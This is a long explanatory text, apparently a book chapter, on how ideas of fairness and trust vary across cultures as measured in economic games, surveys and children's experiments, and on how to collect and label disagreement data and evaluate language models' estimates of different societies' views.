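Players don't explain their fines, so the fines alone don't show that people in these cities have a reversed idea of fairness. A player who fined a big contributor may have been taking revenge for a fine in an earlier round, or may have thought the contributor was showing off and making everyone else look stingy.

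### What children do

If culture shapes the sense of fairness, children in different societies should start out with similar ideas of what is fair and differ more as they get older. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair saw how the experimenter had divided some sweets and could accept the division or reject it, which left both children with nothing.

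By middle childhood, children in all seven societies refused divisions that gave them less than the other child. Children in only three of the societies, Canada, Uganda and the United States, also came to refuse divisions that gave them more, and they did so at a later age. Refusing the larger share is hard to call simply Western, since Ugandan children did it too. The team tested no hunter-gatherers, so even refusing the smaller share may not be universal.

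In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (2015), Marie Schäfer, Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello tested how children share the rewards of a joint task when one partner has done more of the work. German children shared them in proportion to what each partner had produced. Samburu children in Kenya, whose herding society gives authority to older men, ignored who had produced more. Children of the Hai||om in Namibia, who live partly by hunting and gathering, shared more equally than either of the other groups, and merit made only a small difference.

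Three groups are too few to show which feature of a society matters. The German result also fits poorly with Norwegian evidence. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that most Norwegian fifth-graders preferred equal shares and that most children favoured rewarding performance only from about the seventh grade. The tasks were different, which may fully explain the difference in results, but the difference is still a reason to be careful with any claim about what "Western children" think.

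### Luck and merit in 60 countries

Small experiments cannot show what a whole population thinks. The largest attempt to find out combined a survey with an experiment. It sorted people by three views of when inequality is fair, and Almås and colleagues define each view by what counts under it. Suppose one basket-maker weaves 20 baskets that sell for 3 each and another weaves 40 that sell for 1 each. Neither controls the prices, and together they earn 100.

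- An egalitarian gives each of them 50.
- A meritocrat divides by what they produced and ignores the luck of the price, which gives the first a third of the money and the second two thirds.
- A libertarian, in this literature, accepts whatever a fair process happened to produce, so the first keeps 60 and the second keeps 40.

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the polling company Gallup asked more than 65,000 people in 60 countries to decide how to divide real money between two workers. Both workers had done a job online, but one had received 6 dollars and the other nothing. The respondent, who had no money at stake, could leave the split unchanged, change it to 4.50 and 1.50, or give each worker 3 dollars. Some respondents learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the winner had done the better work. A third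 group also learned that a lottery had picked the winner, but half of any money they moved would be lost.

The researchers scored each decision by dividing the gap between the two workers' pay by their total pay. Leaving 6 and 0 scores 1, the middle option scores 3/6 = 0.5, and equal pay scores 0. In draft slides for the study, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) report that people left 0.259 more inequality in place when the winner had earned it, but only 0.050 more when money was lost in the transfer. The source of the inequality mattered to people about five times as much as the cost of removing it.

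People in different countries disagreed mainly about luck. Norwegians left the least inequality in place when a lottery had caused it, and people in China and Vietnam left the most. The meritocratic view was most common in Western countries, and the libertarian view had strong support in China and India. But Western countries did not always favour more equality than others. In the draft rankings for luck, Jordan and Egypt come fourth and fifth from the equal end, just behind the Netherlands, while Germany is 37th.

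The lottery may have meant different things to different people. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway (*Which inequalities do people think are okay?*) that people in some cultures do not believe in luck and see a meaning in every event. Someone who thinks the winner was meant to win may still distinguish luck from merit.

Each respondent made only one decision, so the researchers could not tell which view any one person held and instead worked out each view's share of a country's respondents by subtraction. If 30 per cent of respondents accept inequality from a lottery and 70 per cent accept it from better work, they count 30 per cent as libertarians, 40 per cent as meritocrats and the remaining 30 per cent as egalitarians. This calculation places every respondent in one of the three groups, even those who hold some other view.

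Other researchers have found many people who don't fit any of the three views. Preuss, Reyes and Somerville (2026), in *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?*, classified American business students by their decisions and could not place 44 per cent of them. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that most of their respondents held positions between these views. They also found that high stakes made little difference to the preferences they measured, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on ordinary survey questions.

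*Inequality always unfair* (2025) confirms the basic result in Mozambique and Viet Nam, where people accept inequality from merit more readily than inequality from luck, and also finds a mixture of fairness views. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the finished version of the 60-country study in September 2026. In *Luck or merit?*, AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, Ingvild Almås adds that merit-based views are most common in countries that are democratic, richer, more equal and more individualistic. These traits tend to occur together, so the pattern does not show which of them matters, or whether people's views shape their institutions or the other way round.

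### Who "most people" are

Survey researchers have long measured trust by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful in dealing with people. Respondents may give the same answer with different people in mind, even though the question sounds easy to translate. A woman who has spent her life among relatives and neighbours may be thinking of them when she says most people can be trusted, while a commuter in a large city who gives the same answer may be thinking of strangers on a train.

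Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel measured the problem in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (2011), using the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The poll had begun to ask separately about trust in close groups, such as family and neighbours, and in distant ones, such as people of another religion or nationality and people met for the first time. For each of 51 countries, the researchers checked which kind of trust correlated more closely with a yes to the standard question. This gave them an estimate of the trust radius, or how far beyond family and acquaintances people's trust extends when they speak of "most people".

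In 41 of the 51 countries, "most people" mainly meant outsiders, so the standard question still has some value. The radius was wider in rich countries and much narrower in countries with a Confucian tradition. Adjusting for this radius changed some countries' rankings considerably. China, for example, fell sharply from near the top.

Where the radius of trust is narrow, people may have little need to trust strangers because relatives, neighbours and reputation already make most of their dealings safe, which the Yamagishis would call assurance. A narrow radius therefore doesn't mean that people are suspicious by nature. The estimate describes a country as a whole, so it can't be used to tell whom a particular respondent had in mind.

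### Whether a question measures the same thing

The same worry applies to longer questionnaires. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment everywhere grows out of a few basic concerns that cultures build on differently. The original list was care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The theory's questionnaire had a single score for fairness, so it could not distinguish people who want equal shares from those who want rewards to match effort.

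Mohammad Atari and colleagues revised the questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). The title refers to the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies that supply most research subjects. The new version, the MFQ-2, has 36 statements, six for each concern, and splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Agreeing that the world would be better if everyone earned the same raises a person's equality score, and agreeing that harder workers should end up with more money raises their proportionality score. In data from 25 populations, answers to the two sets of statements behaved as separate scales. The cousins in the building-job example could all score high on fairness in the old questionnaire and still disagree about the shares.

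Before comparing such scores between countries, researchers need to test for measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in the same way in each population. The usual model treats an answer as

answer = τ + λ × concern + error

Here "concern" is what the researcher wants to know but cannot observe directly. Lambda (λ) is how strongly the answer depends on concern, and tau (τ) is the answer that someone with no concern would give.

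Suppose people in two countries have the same average concern for proportionality, 5 on a hidden scale from 0 to 10. In one country, τ is 1 and λ is 0.4, so the average answer is 1 + 0.4 × 5, or 3. In the other, people think it polite to agree with an interviewer, which raises τ to 1.6 and the average answer to 3.6. Someone who compared the averages would mistake this difference in politeness for a cultural difference in fairness.

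Researchers test for this in stages. They check whether the same statements group together in every population, then whether the values of λ match, and then the values of τ. To test λ and τ, they force the values to be equal across countries and see whether the model fits the answers noticeably worse. If λ matches, they can compare how the concern relates to things such as age or religion. To compare averages, they also need τ to match.

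Questionnaires rarely show full invariance across many countries. Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier (2020) tested a short form of the original moral foundations questionnaire in 27 countries and could not confirm that its questions grouped into the five intended concerns. Atari and colleagues report better results for the MFQ-2, partly because they used a method that tolerates some mismatch between populations.

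The test compares statements with one another, so it catches a single badly translated statement, but even a perfect result can miss a shift in meaning that affects all of them equally. If a translator used a word closer to "lawful" wherever the original had "fair", the answers might still form a consistent scale, but it would measure something other than fairness. The problem is worse for the standard trust question, because it is a single question with no others to compare it with.

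### A word for "fair"

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka thinks this kind of mistranslation is hard to avoid. In *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006), she argues that everyday "fair" is a distinctively English idea with no exact equivalent in many other languages. She compares words by defining each one in a small vocabulary that she believes every language has, including "good", "want" and "people". On her account, "fair" is roughly about how people may treat one another when each wants something, under rules they could all accept. German has "gerecht", which is closer to "just", and German speakers have also borrowed "fair" from English.

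The games partly test whether having a word for "fair" affects how people respond to low offers. If Wierzbicka is right, the Hadza probably have no exact word for "fair", yet Hadza responders refused nine of the 21 offers of 20 per cent or less, so people evidently don't need the English word to turn down a small share. The Tsimane, Machiguenga and Quichua presumably lack the word too, and they accepted nearly every offer, so lacking the word doesn't predict whether people will refuse a low offer.

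This evidence counts against the view that people without a word for fairness have no concern for it. It does little to weaken Wierzbicka's own claim, which is about meaning. A Hadza player may have refused an offer out of anger or pride, or because camp life had taught him to demand a share from anyone with something to give. Somebody would have to ask him in his own language what was wrong with the offer to find out whether he had anything like "unfair" in mind.

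A strength of the 60-country experiment is that its choice between 6 dollars and 3 dollars does not use the word "unfair". The same survey asked whether economic differences in the respondent's country were "unfair", so translators had to choose a word for it. Where the two kinds of answer disagree, the wording is one of the first things to check.

### How much people share

The children's dislike of getting less is the most consistent of these findings, but it is weak evidence for a shared idea of fairness, because a child who cares only about not losing to another child would refuse the same sweets. Refusing to get more is better evidence, but the seven societies differed on this.

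The respondents in the 60-country study are more informative because they had nothing to gain. On average they still treated a prize won by better work differently from one won in a lottery, which suggests that the idea of deserving something is very widespread. It has much less influence in some places than in others, and the difference in treatment was smallest in India and China. Respondents could not choose to reward the older worker, or the one with more children, so we can learn little from the experiment about rank or need.

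The evidence supports a modest common core. People in every society studied care about more than their own money, and most of them think that some inequalities need a better justification than others. This is close to Rawls's idea that people can share a concept of justice while holding different conceptions of it. A model can reasonably predict that someone anywhere may resent a small share, but it cannot infer from this whether she would prefer equal pay, a reward for her work or an acknowledgement of her age.

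### Differences inside a country

People in the same society often differ a great deal from its average. Hadza in the large camp offered 40 per cent on average and those in small camps offered 27 per cent, a gap about as large as the one between the Aché and Hadza averages. Norway and the United States have similar shares of meritocrats, but Norway has more egalitarians and the United States has more libertarians. A single "American view" or "Norwegian view" would therefore misdescribe a large part of each population. Among Norwegian 15-year-olds, those from poorer and less educated families were more likely to choose equal shares.

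In *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, Bechert and Osberg (2026) tried to measure how much of the world's disagreement about pay is between countries. They used answers from 51,582 people in 34 countries about what the chairman of a large company and an unskilled factory worker should each earn. Averaged across countries, the median respondent thought the chairman should earn about five times as much as the worker. Only 4.9 per cent of the variation in these ratios was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

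The figure comes from a statistic that gives great weight to extreme answers, so a few people who would pay the chairman hundreds of times as much can hide a real difference between two countries' typical views. Bechert and Osberg themselves attribute 86.3 per cent of the variation within countries to the least egalitarian fifth of respondents. The question also covers only the top and bottom of the pay scale, not luck, on which the 60 countries differed most. Their result is a reason not to treat each nation as having one opinion, but it does not show that country hardly matters.

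Assuming that an individual matches their country's average is called the ecological fallacy. NHH's *Fair or Unfair?* describes a follow-up experiment in which adults decided whether to equalise the earnings of two children who had done the same task. In Norway 62 per cent equalised them fully, compared with 19 per cent in Shanghai, which is a very large difference for social science. Yet if we pick one adult at random from each place, there is only about a 50 per cent chance (0.62 × 0.81) that the Norwegian equalises fully and the Shanghai adult does not. There is about a 43 per cent chance that both or neither do, and about a 7 per cent chance that only the Shanghai adult does, the reverse of what the averages suggest.

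Knowing where someone lives therefore improves a guess about her view of fairness, but the guess could still easily be wrong. Other facts about her can help. Almås and colleagues cite research in which people became less willing, after a period of unemployment, to accept that others were entitled to what they had earned. Ana has lost her job and has two children to support, which may be more useful to know than her nationality.

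## Collecting and labelling interactions

If losing a job changes what people think is fair, a model can learn this only from text that mentions the job loss. Researchers gather such text into datasets. Each example usually consists of a story or conversation and one or more labels, which record somebody's judgment of it. Developers train a model on some examples and test it on others. The researchers have to decide where to get the text, what the labels should record and whom to ask for them.

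### Where the text comes from

| Source | Realism | Consent | Cultural coverage | Risk that a model has already seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented vignettes | Low | Easy | Depends on the writers | High once published |
| Advice forums | Fairly high, but one-sided | Posters did not agree to this use | Narrow | Very high |
| Staged dialogues | Moderate | Easy to ask for beforehand | Depends on recruitment | Low until published |
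| Recorded disputes | Highest | Hard to get from everyone | Wide in principle | Low if private, high if broadcast |
| Text written by models | Varies with the language | Nobody to ask | Limited by the model's training | New wording, but familiar patterns |

*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues in the *Northern European Journal of Language Technology*, reviewed 45 datasets and found that most of their web text comes from Reddit. On one Reddit forum, people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong, so each post comes with labels. Anonymity may make people more candid, but Reddit's users are mostly young men in North America, and each poster tells only one side. Because developers train models on much of the public web, a model that agrees with the voters may already have seen their verdicts in training.

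Real disputes are the best material but the hardest to get. To record cousins arguing over supper, a researcher would need permission from everybody at the table, including the eldest, whom the recording might show in a bad light. Families who agree to be recorded may quarrel less than those who refuse, or behave better while the recorder is running. In a staged dispute, researchers can ask for consent first, and they know exactly what they told each person. But the stakes are mostly imaginary, and participants who are strangers have no shared history.

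A language model can write thousands of conversations quickly, but testing another model on them is partly circular, because both learned from similar text. Quality also varies between languages. In *NormDial* (Li, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023), people rated how natural conversations sounded on a five-point scale. In English, the chatbot ChatGPT's conversations scored 4.41 and human writers' scored 4.15. In Chinese, ChatGPT's scored 3.78 and human writers' scored 4.50. Newer models may have closed this gap, but a builder would still need to check each language separately.

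Any text that researchers publish may end up in the next model's training data, so it makes sense to keep some test examples private.

### What existing datasets contain

New datasets often reuse old ones. Clausen and colleagues group 27 of the 45 datasets into families that share material and list the other 18 as independent. Most of the 27 derive from ETHICS, Scruples and Social-Chem-101, three collections from 2020 and 2021 that rely heavily on Reddit and on crowdworkers (people paid small amounts to do short tasks online). The Commonsense Norm Bank, which researchers used to train a moral-advice system called Delphi, belongs to the same family.

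Datasets that reuse existing material can inherit its faults. Crowdworkers in North America and Britain wrote the justice examples in ETHICS. One example treats it as reasonable to say that you deserve money from the government because you lost your job, and unreasonable to say so because you want to buy a boat. Few people would accept the second reason, but people with different conceptions of justice disagree about whether losing a job creates a claim on public money.

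MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, reuses scenarios from ETHICS in questions about which actions were wrong by ordinary American standards in 2020. OpenAI then published the exam in other languages. In the French version of one scenario, the narrator turns up the radio to match the neighbour's noise, but in the German version it is to stop the neighbour sleeping. A model that gives different verdicts in French and German may be judging two different stories correctly. Global-MMLU, a later multilingual exam, takes ten of its languages directly from OpenAI's version.

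Four other datasets are closer to what a builder would need for fairness and trust, though none is a ready-made solution.

*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) contains chatbots' replies to prompts, along with "rules of thumb" that crowdworkers wrote to capture what could explain why a reply seemed acceptable or not. The chatbots are out of date, but recording the rule behind a remark is still a good idea. The exchanges are between a person and a machine, so they contain little of the history that people have with one another.

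For *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) collected statements about matters such as immigration and social welfare from governments, news agencies and campaigning groups, and labelled the values in them. Native or near-native speakers chose the statements in the original languages. The statements are public positions, but the labelling procedure would also work for conversations. Each labeller first proposed labels for 50 statements, and the group agreed on a common list. Three people then labelled each statement separately, and the group met to discuss hard cases, revised the definitions and went through the 156 statements on which they still differed. All five labellers were white and lived in the United States, Britain or the European Union, so their agreement is weak evidence of how people in Turkey would label the Turkish statements.

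NormDial is a dataset of Chinese and English conversations that follow or break a social norm, such as how to accept a compliment from someone of higher status. ChatGPT labelled each turn, and people who checked a sample agreed with only 54 per cent of its violation labels in Chinese and 51 per cent in English. Many of the turns it wrongly labelled as violations led up to the actual violation. Much of the material is about manners, so a violation is not necessarily an injustice.

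In *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) staged a dispute between a buyer and a seller over a basketball shirt for the buyer's sick nephew. They gave each side a different version of events and told each that the other had posted a bad review. Before the chat, participants divided 100 points among four aims, including a refund and an apology, and explained their priorities. Afterwards they rated whether the process had been fair. Developers can therefore compare what people said in the chat with what they wanted and how fair they thought the process was.

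About 18 per cent of these disputes ended with somebody walking away, compared with 3.5 per cent in a similar exercise about making a deal, so participants seem to have taken the conflict somewhat seriously. But the disputes all used one scenario and involved anonymous strangers, some of whom were unknowingly arguing with the language model GPT-4. Participants came from more than 75 countries, though 826 of the 1,315 pairs in which both people came from the same country were American.

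| Dataset | Size | Languages | Who did the labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | 38,000 prompts and replies; 99,000 rules of thumb | English | Crowdworkers |
| CIVICS | 699 statements from nine national contexts | English, French, German, Italian, Turkish | Five of its authors |
| NormDial | 4,231 dialogues; 29,550 turns | Chinese, English | ChatGPT, with human checks on a sample |
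| KODIS | 4,061 participants | English, with more planned | The participants; GPT-4o for emotions |

Microsoft Research's *Global AI Value Challenge* (2026) invited researchers in any field to submit new, realistic dilemmas from May to August that year, each with a proposed answer and a justification. It offered 200 or 500 yuan for each accepted dilemma. AI models tried each one first, and expert reviewers saw only those the models failed to answer correctly. This screening removes easy questions, but it selects for what current models get wrong, which may not be what people most often ask about. It also assumes that each dilemma has a correct answer, whereas in a case like the cousins', the answer depends on whose standard applies.

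### What to record about an interaction

Labelling an interaction only as "unfair" leaves out most of what a model needs to learn. *Measuring a Text's Fairness Dimensions Using Machine Learning* (Izzidien, Romero and colleagues, 2021) scored single sentences as fair or unfair by comparing their wording with language about factors such as responsibility and harm. The score does not record who objects or by what standard.

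A more useful scheme has six entries. The last column applies it to the middle cousin's reply after the eldest announced equal shares: "I see. You decided already."

| Entry | What to record | The middle cousin's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Words or act | The exact passage that prompted the label | "You decided already" |
| Concept at stake | A kind of justice, trust, or none | Procedural justice; perhaps also distributive justice or trust |
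| Who has the complaint | The person wronged, and by whom | The middle cousin, against the eldest, if this is a complaint |
| Rule appealed to | The rule that would make sense of the complaint | People who did the work should have a say in dividing the pay |
| Whose standard it is | The speaker's, the family's, the labeller's or someone else's | Hers; the eldest may not share it |
| What information is missing | Facts that could change the other entries | Her tone, and how the family usually decides such things |

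The entries show where two labellers disagree. One labeller might think the cousin is objecting, while the other thinks she is accepting her elder's decision. They disagree about who has a complaint, but may still agree that an eldest cousin should consult the others. A single "fair or unfair" label would make this look like a disagreement about fairness.

The entry for missing information has a precedent in Scruples, where voters could answer "INFO" instead of blaming anyone. It lets labellers avoid guessing, but they can also use it to avoid difficult judgements, so the scheme has them specify the missing fact. If a labeller writes "How does this family usually decide?", a model could learn to ask the same question.

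A labeller should fill in the entries before reading what happens next, and again afterwards. If the eldest offers the middle cousin 500 and she is still upset, a labeller might drop distributive justice from the second version. With both versions, a builder can test whether a model changes its reading for the same reason as the labeller. The dataset also needs plenty of ordinary exchanges in which the right entry is "none", because test scenarios tend to highlight the moral issue in advance.

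### Why labels must not be pooled

Suppose ten labellers from each of two groups read about the cousins and say whether the equal split is unfair. Eight in the first group say it is, but only three in the second do. A builder who pools the answers labels the split "unfair" by 11 votes to 9, although seven of the ten labellers in the second group disagree.

Pooling also makes the labellers look less reliable. A common check is pairwise agreement, the share of all possible pairs of labellers who gave the same answer. Ten people make 45 pairs. In the first group, the eight who said "unfair" make 28 agreeing pairs and the other two make one, so agreement is 29/45, or 0.64. The second group split three to seven, so its agreement is (3 + 21)/45, or 0.53. All 20 people together make 190 pairs, of which 55 + 36 = 91 agree. That is 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 expected from two people tossing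 coins. A builder who saw only the pooled figure might discard the example as meaningless, even though much of the disagreement is between the groups.

Some researchers train and test models on the full spread of answers instead of the majority answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes competitions that score models by how closely their predicted spread matches the real one. This doesn't help if the answers are pooled across groups. A model that predicts a 0.55 chance of "unfair" for everyone matches the pooled answers perfectly, but it is wrong by 0.25 for each group, because the right figure is 0.80 for the first group and 0.30 for the second.

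Ten people per group is a small sample, however. Randomly reassigning these 20 answers to the two groups would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. A builder should look for the same gap across many examples before concluding that the groups differ.

The safest course is to store each person's answer separately, along with relevant facts about the person, such as where they grew up. A builder can calculate averages later, but cannot recover individual answers from a majority label. This also avoids deciding too early which groups matter.

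Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, showed that using each labeller's individual answers can help a model predict how that person will label a text. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained labellers had marked for fairness and four other moral concerns. A standard model, which gave the same answer for every labeller, scored 62.6 out of 100 at predicting individual labels. (The score, F1, combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds.) Adding a component that learned how each labeller responded to the text raised the score to 72.8. For fairness alone, the score rose less, from 69.7 to 74.9.

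Some of the improvement probably reflects people's labelling habits more than their moral outlook. A simpler version that learned only how readily each person used each label already scored 66.8. For example, a careless labeller who ticks "not a moral issue" every time is very easy to predict.

### Telling disagreement from carelessness

People label the same text differently for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The interview questions in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguish labels that break the guidelines from cases that are ambiguous, impossible to label, or dependent on the labeller's values. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) adds faults in the labelling scheme. If labellers are unsure where a category ends, clearer instructions may be enough. If two categories often occur together, the builder may have to redesign them. Procedural and interpersonal justice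 could be such a pair, since the eldest's announcement at supper raises both.

Many of the early differences between labellers in CIVICS came from how they used the labels and had little to do with their values. Some applied a label only when a matching keyword appeared, while others applied every label that might be relevant. Labellers were also unsure how "support" differed from "accessibility". They could settle these questions through discussion without anyone having to change their moral views.

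The most direct check is to ask labellers for their reasons. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) defines an error as a label that someone gives for an invalid reason, such as misunderstanding the instructions. A labeller who answers "Unfair, because she got less than the youngest" has made an error, since all three cousins get 300. "Unfair, because she worked five days" gives a valid reason, so the label isn't an error even if every other labeller disagrees.

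Timing can also help identify careless labelling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels for political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Labellers confused "negative" with "neutral" throughout, because indirect criticism in Setswana can read as either. In later batches they began to confuse all the labels with one another, which suggests they were no longer paying attention. Simple attention checks catch the worst cases early. Hale and colleagues asked participants how many legs a cat has, and excluded anyone who failed such questions.

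Builders can also estimate carelessness statistically. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each group has one true label for each example. An attentive labeller gives the group's label, and an inattentive one picks a label without regard to the example. The program estimates the group labels and attention rates that best explain all the answers together. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a labeller is attentive on 90 per cent of examples and chooses at random on the rest. She will give her group's label 95 per cent of the time, or on about 38 of 40 examples. A labeller who is never attentive will match on about 20.

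A method that ignores which group a labeller belongs to can mistake careful work for careless work. If her group differs from the majority on 40 per cent of the examples, she will match the majority only 60 per cent of the time even if she never makes a mistake. In simulations with 150 labellers, NUTMEG, which uses information about groups, estimated their reliability with a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, where 1 is perfect. An older method that assumes one right answer for everybody reached 0.58. NUTMEG was less accurate for the minority group because some examples had too few minority labels.

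Its main assumption also fits moral questions poorly. With the 20 labellers above, the method would treat the three people in the second group who said "unfair" as having made a mistake, though they may have thought hard about their answer. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups disagree internally and call the assumption a simplification. A builder can use the method to decide whose answers to look at more closely, but should read those labellers' reasons before deleting any answers.

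### Asking ordinary people to apply theory

Clausen and colleagues object that laypeople do the hardest part of building many datasets, which is turning a theory of justice into good examples. This takes knowledge of the theory and of survey design, but anonymous crowdworkers did it for ETHICS. If a crowdworker labels the cousin's reply "procedural justice", the label may reflect only a guess at what the term means. Clausen and colleagues recommend that researchers from several disciplines do this work together.

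One reply is that the suitability of crowdworkers' labels depends on what the labels are for. Crowdworkers are poor judges of what a philosophical theory implies, but they are much better placed to say what people like themselves resent, and no expert can settle that for them. Clausen and colleagues likewise consider lay labels suitable for comparing a model with people, preferably using representative surveys, but not for checking whether a model follows a theory consistently.

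Researchers can also train the labellers, but training does not remove disagreement. The 23 trained labellers in Ren and colleagues' data still had only low to moderate agreement. Experts could label the data instead, but there are few of them and they tend to resemble one another.

The builder can instead divide the work between laypeople and researchers. Laypeople answer plain questions, such as "What is she upset about?", "What should he have done?" and "Would people in your family see it that way?" Researchers translate the answers into terms such as "procedural justice" and keep the originals so others can check the translation. Where possible, the people in the dispute should answer as well, as they did in KODIS. They know things no outside labeller can see, though they may be defending themselves.

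Even a plain question is hard to translate if it contains the word "fair". Researchers can avoid the word by asking a participant "What should he have done instead?" If she answers "He should have asked me first", they can record that as a rule.

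## Testing whether a model knows what different societies hold

Researchers can check whether a model correctly predicts how people in a country answer a question about fairness. They don't need labellers, because international polls such as the World Values Survey have already collected the answers. This tests only attribution, so a model does well if it correctly estimates how strongly Moroccans would object to something, whatever its own verdict would be.

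### The procedure

The World Values Survey includes the statement that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. A researcher can present this statement to a model in several ways to test different things.

| What the researcher asks | What the answer shows |
|---|---|
| How far do you agree? | The model's default answer |
| How far would an average person from Egypt agree? | Its estimate for a country |
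| How far do you agree? (asked in Arabic) | Whether the language changes its default answer |

In the second question, called a country prompt, the researcher asks the model to answer as an average person from a named country. The researcher repeats this several times for every statement and country, because a model's answers vary, and compares the averages with those of real respondents.

A model that answers a values survey much as a Swede would may still know what Nigerians think, so its own answers are not a good test of that knowledge. In June 2026 The Economist gave the World Values Survey questionnaire to 25 leading models. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), the models were often more secular, and more concerned about civil rights and the environment, than the average respondent in any country surveyed. Two went further in this direction than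 Sweden, and none came close to the values of Latin America or Africa. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Ramezani and Xu, which found that models' own ethics did not match their estimates of other people's norms across 75 countries.

For fairness and trust, the test can cover more than opinions. A researcher could ask a model how much inequality people in Norway and China left in place after a lottery, or what share of people in each country trust somebody they have just met. Separate questions about trust in strangers and in neighbours would work better than one about "most people", which is ambiguous.

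A model may score well because it has memorised published survey results, so a tester should include some results that researchers have not yet published.

### Why correlation misleads

Suppose people in four countries score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on average, and a model estimates 4.4, 4.8, 5.2 and 5.6. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Here it is 1, the highest possible value, because each estimate equals 4 plus a fifth of the real score. But the real scores span 6 points and the estimates span only 1.2. Researchers use the term "compressed variation" when a model's estimates for different societies lie closer together than the societies' real answers.

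Two other invented models show what else can go wrong.

| Model | Estimates (real scores 2, 4, 6, 8) | Correlation | Spread, as a share of the real one | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 4.4, 4.8, 5.2, 5.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Too high everywhere | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbours swapped | 4, 2, 8, 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |

Answering 5 for every country would give an average error of 2. The compressed model does only slightly better, despite its perfect correlation, and the model that swaps neighbours does no better. A tester should therefore report the correlation, the spread and the size of the errors together, and say whether the model's answers tend to be too high or too low.

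Mixing several topics can inflate the correlation further. Suppose people in three countries rate the acceptability of bribery at 1, 2 and 3 out of 10, and that of divorce at 6, 7 and 8. A model that answers 2 for bribery and 7 for divorce, whichever country the researcher names, has a correlation of 0.95 with the six real ratings. Its answers reflect that people mind bribery more than divorce, but not how the countries differ. Looking at each topic separately reveals the problem.

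*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared models' moral scores for different countries with international survey data and found that the models' scores tended to differ less between countries than the survey answers did. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tested 20 models on two surveys, one covering 19 topics in 55 countries and the other 8 topics in 39. The best models matched the survey answers closely overall, but the models matched answers from Western regions clearly better than those from other regions. A model that applied one roughly Western ranking of topics everywhere could produce both the close overall match and the better match for Western regions, so a close overall match is not evidence that a model knows how societies differ.

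A model can also compress the differences between people within a country, where most disagreement about fairness lies. If half the people in one country choose 1 on a five-point scale and the other half choose 5, their average is 3, the same as in a country where everyone chooses 3. Asking the model about the average person in each country won't reveal this difference, but asking how many people in 100 would choose each answer can.

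### Six values in 48 countries

The psychologists Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari used country prompts in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). They compared models' estimates with the answers of 90,802 people in 48 countries, according to Dolan's (2026) account of the published study, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. (The preprint gives 93,198.) Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, moral statements covering the six concerns of the MFQ-2, the questionnaire that splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The team weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

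The team explains in an article for La Nación that in 2024 it asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to rate the same statements as an average citizen of each country would. One statement about purity was that people should treat the human body like a temple. The team asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 answers.

| Where | How the estimates went wrong |
|---|---|
| Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia | Moral concern too high overall, often for care and authority |
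| Non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia | Moral concern too low overall |
| Most countries, especially less Westernised ones | Equality and purity too low |
| The Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa | Largest total errors |

Across all the countries, the models overestimated care the most and underestimated purity the most. Their low estimates for equality are more relevant to fairness. A model with this error might understate how much people in Morocco care about equal shares. The questionnaire does not cover trust, so the study cannot show whether models misjudge that too.

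The team measured the total error for a country as a Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors on the six values. If a model is 0.3 too low on every value, the distance is √(6 × 0.09), or about 0.73. A model that is 0.73 too high on purity and right about everything else has the same distance. The distance can therefore show which countries a model is least accurate about, but the separate errors are needed to show what it gets wrong.

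Overestimating one country and underestimating another can also change the gap between them. Suppose the real averages are 3.5 in one country and 4.2 in another, and a model estimates 3.8 and 3.9. Each error is 0.3, but the gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1. If the first country had the higher real average, the same errors would widen the gap.

Some of the underestimates may reflect how people answer questionnaires more than their moral views. Where people tend to agree with statements out of politeness, a model that does not imitate this habit will seem to underestimate their concern for all six values. Suppose respondents average 4.5 for purity and 4.3 for care, and a model estimates 3.9 and 3.7. Each estimate is 0.6 too low, but the model is right that purity scores slightly higher. A researcher can check for this by subtracting each country's overall average before comparing the values. This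 habit could explain low estimates for all six values, but not why the models overestimated care and underestimated purity.

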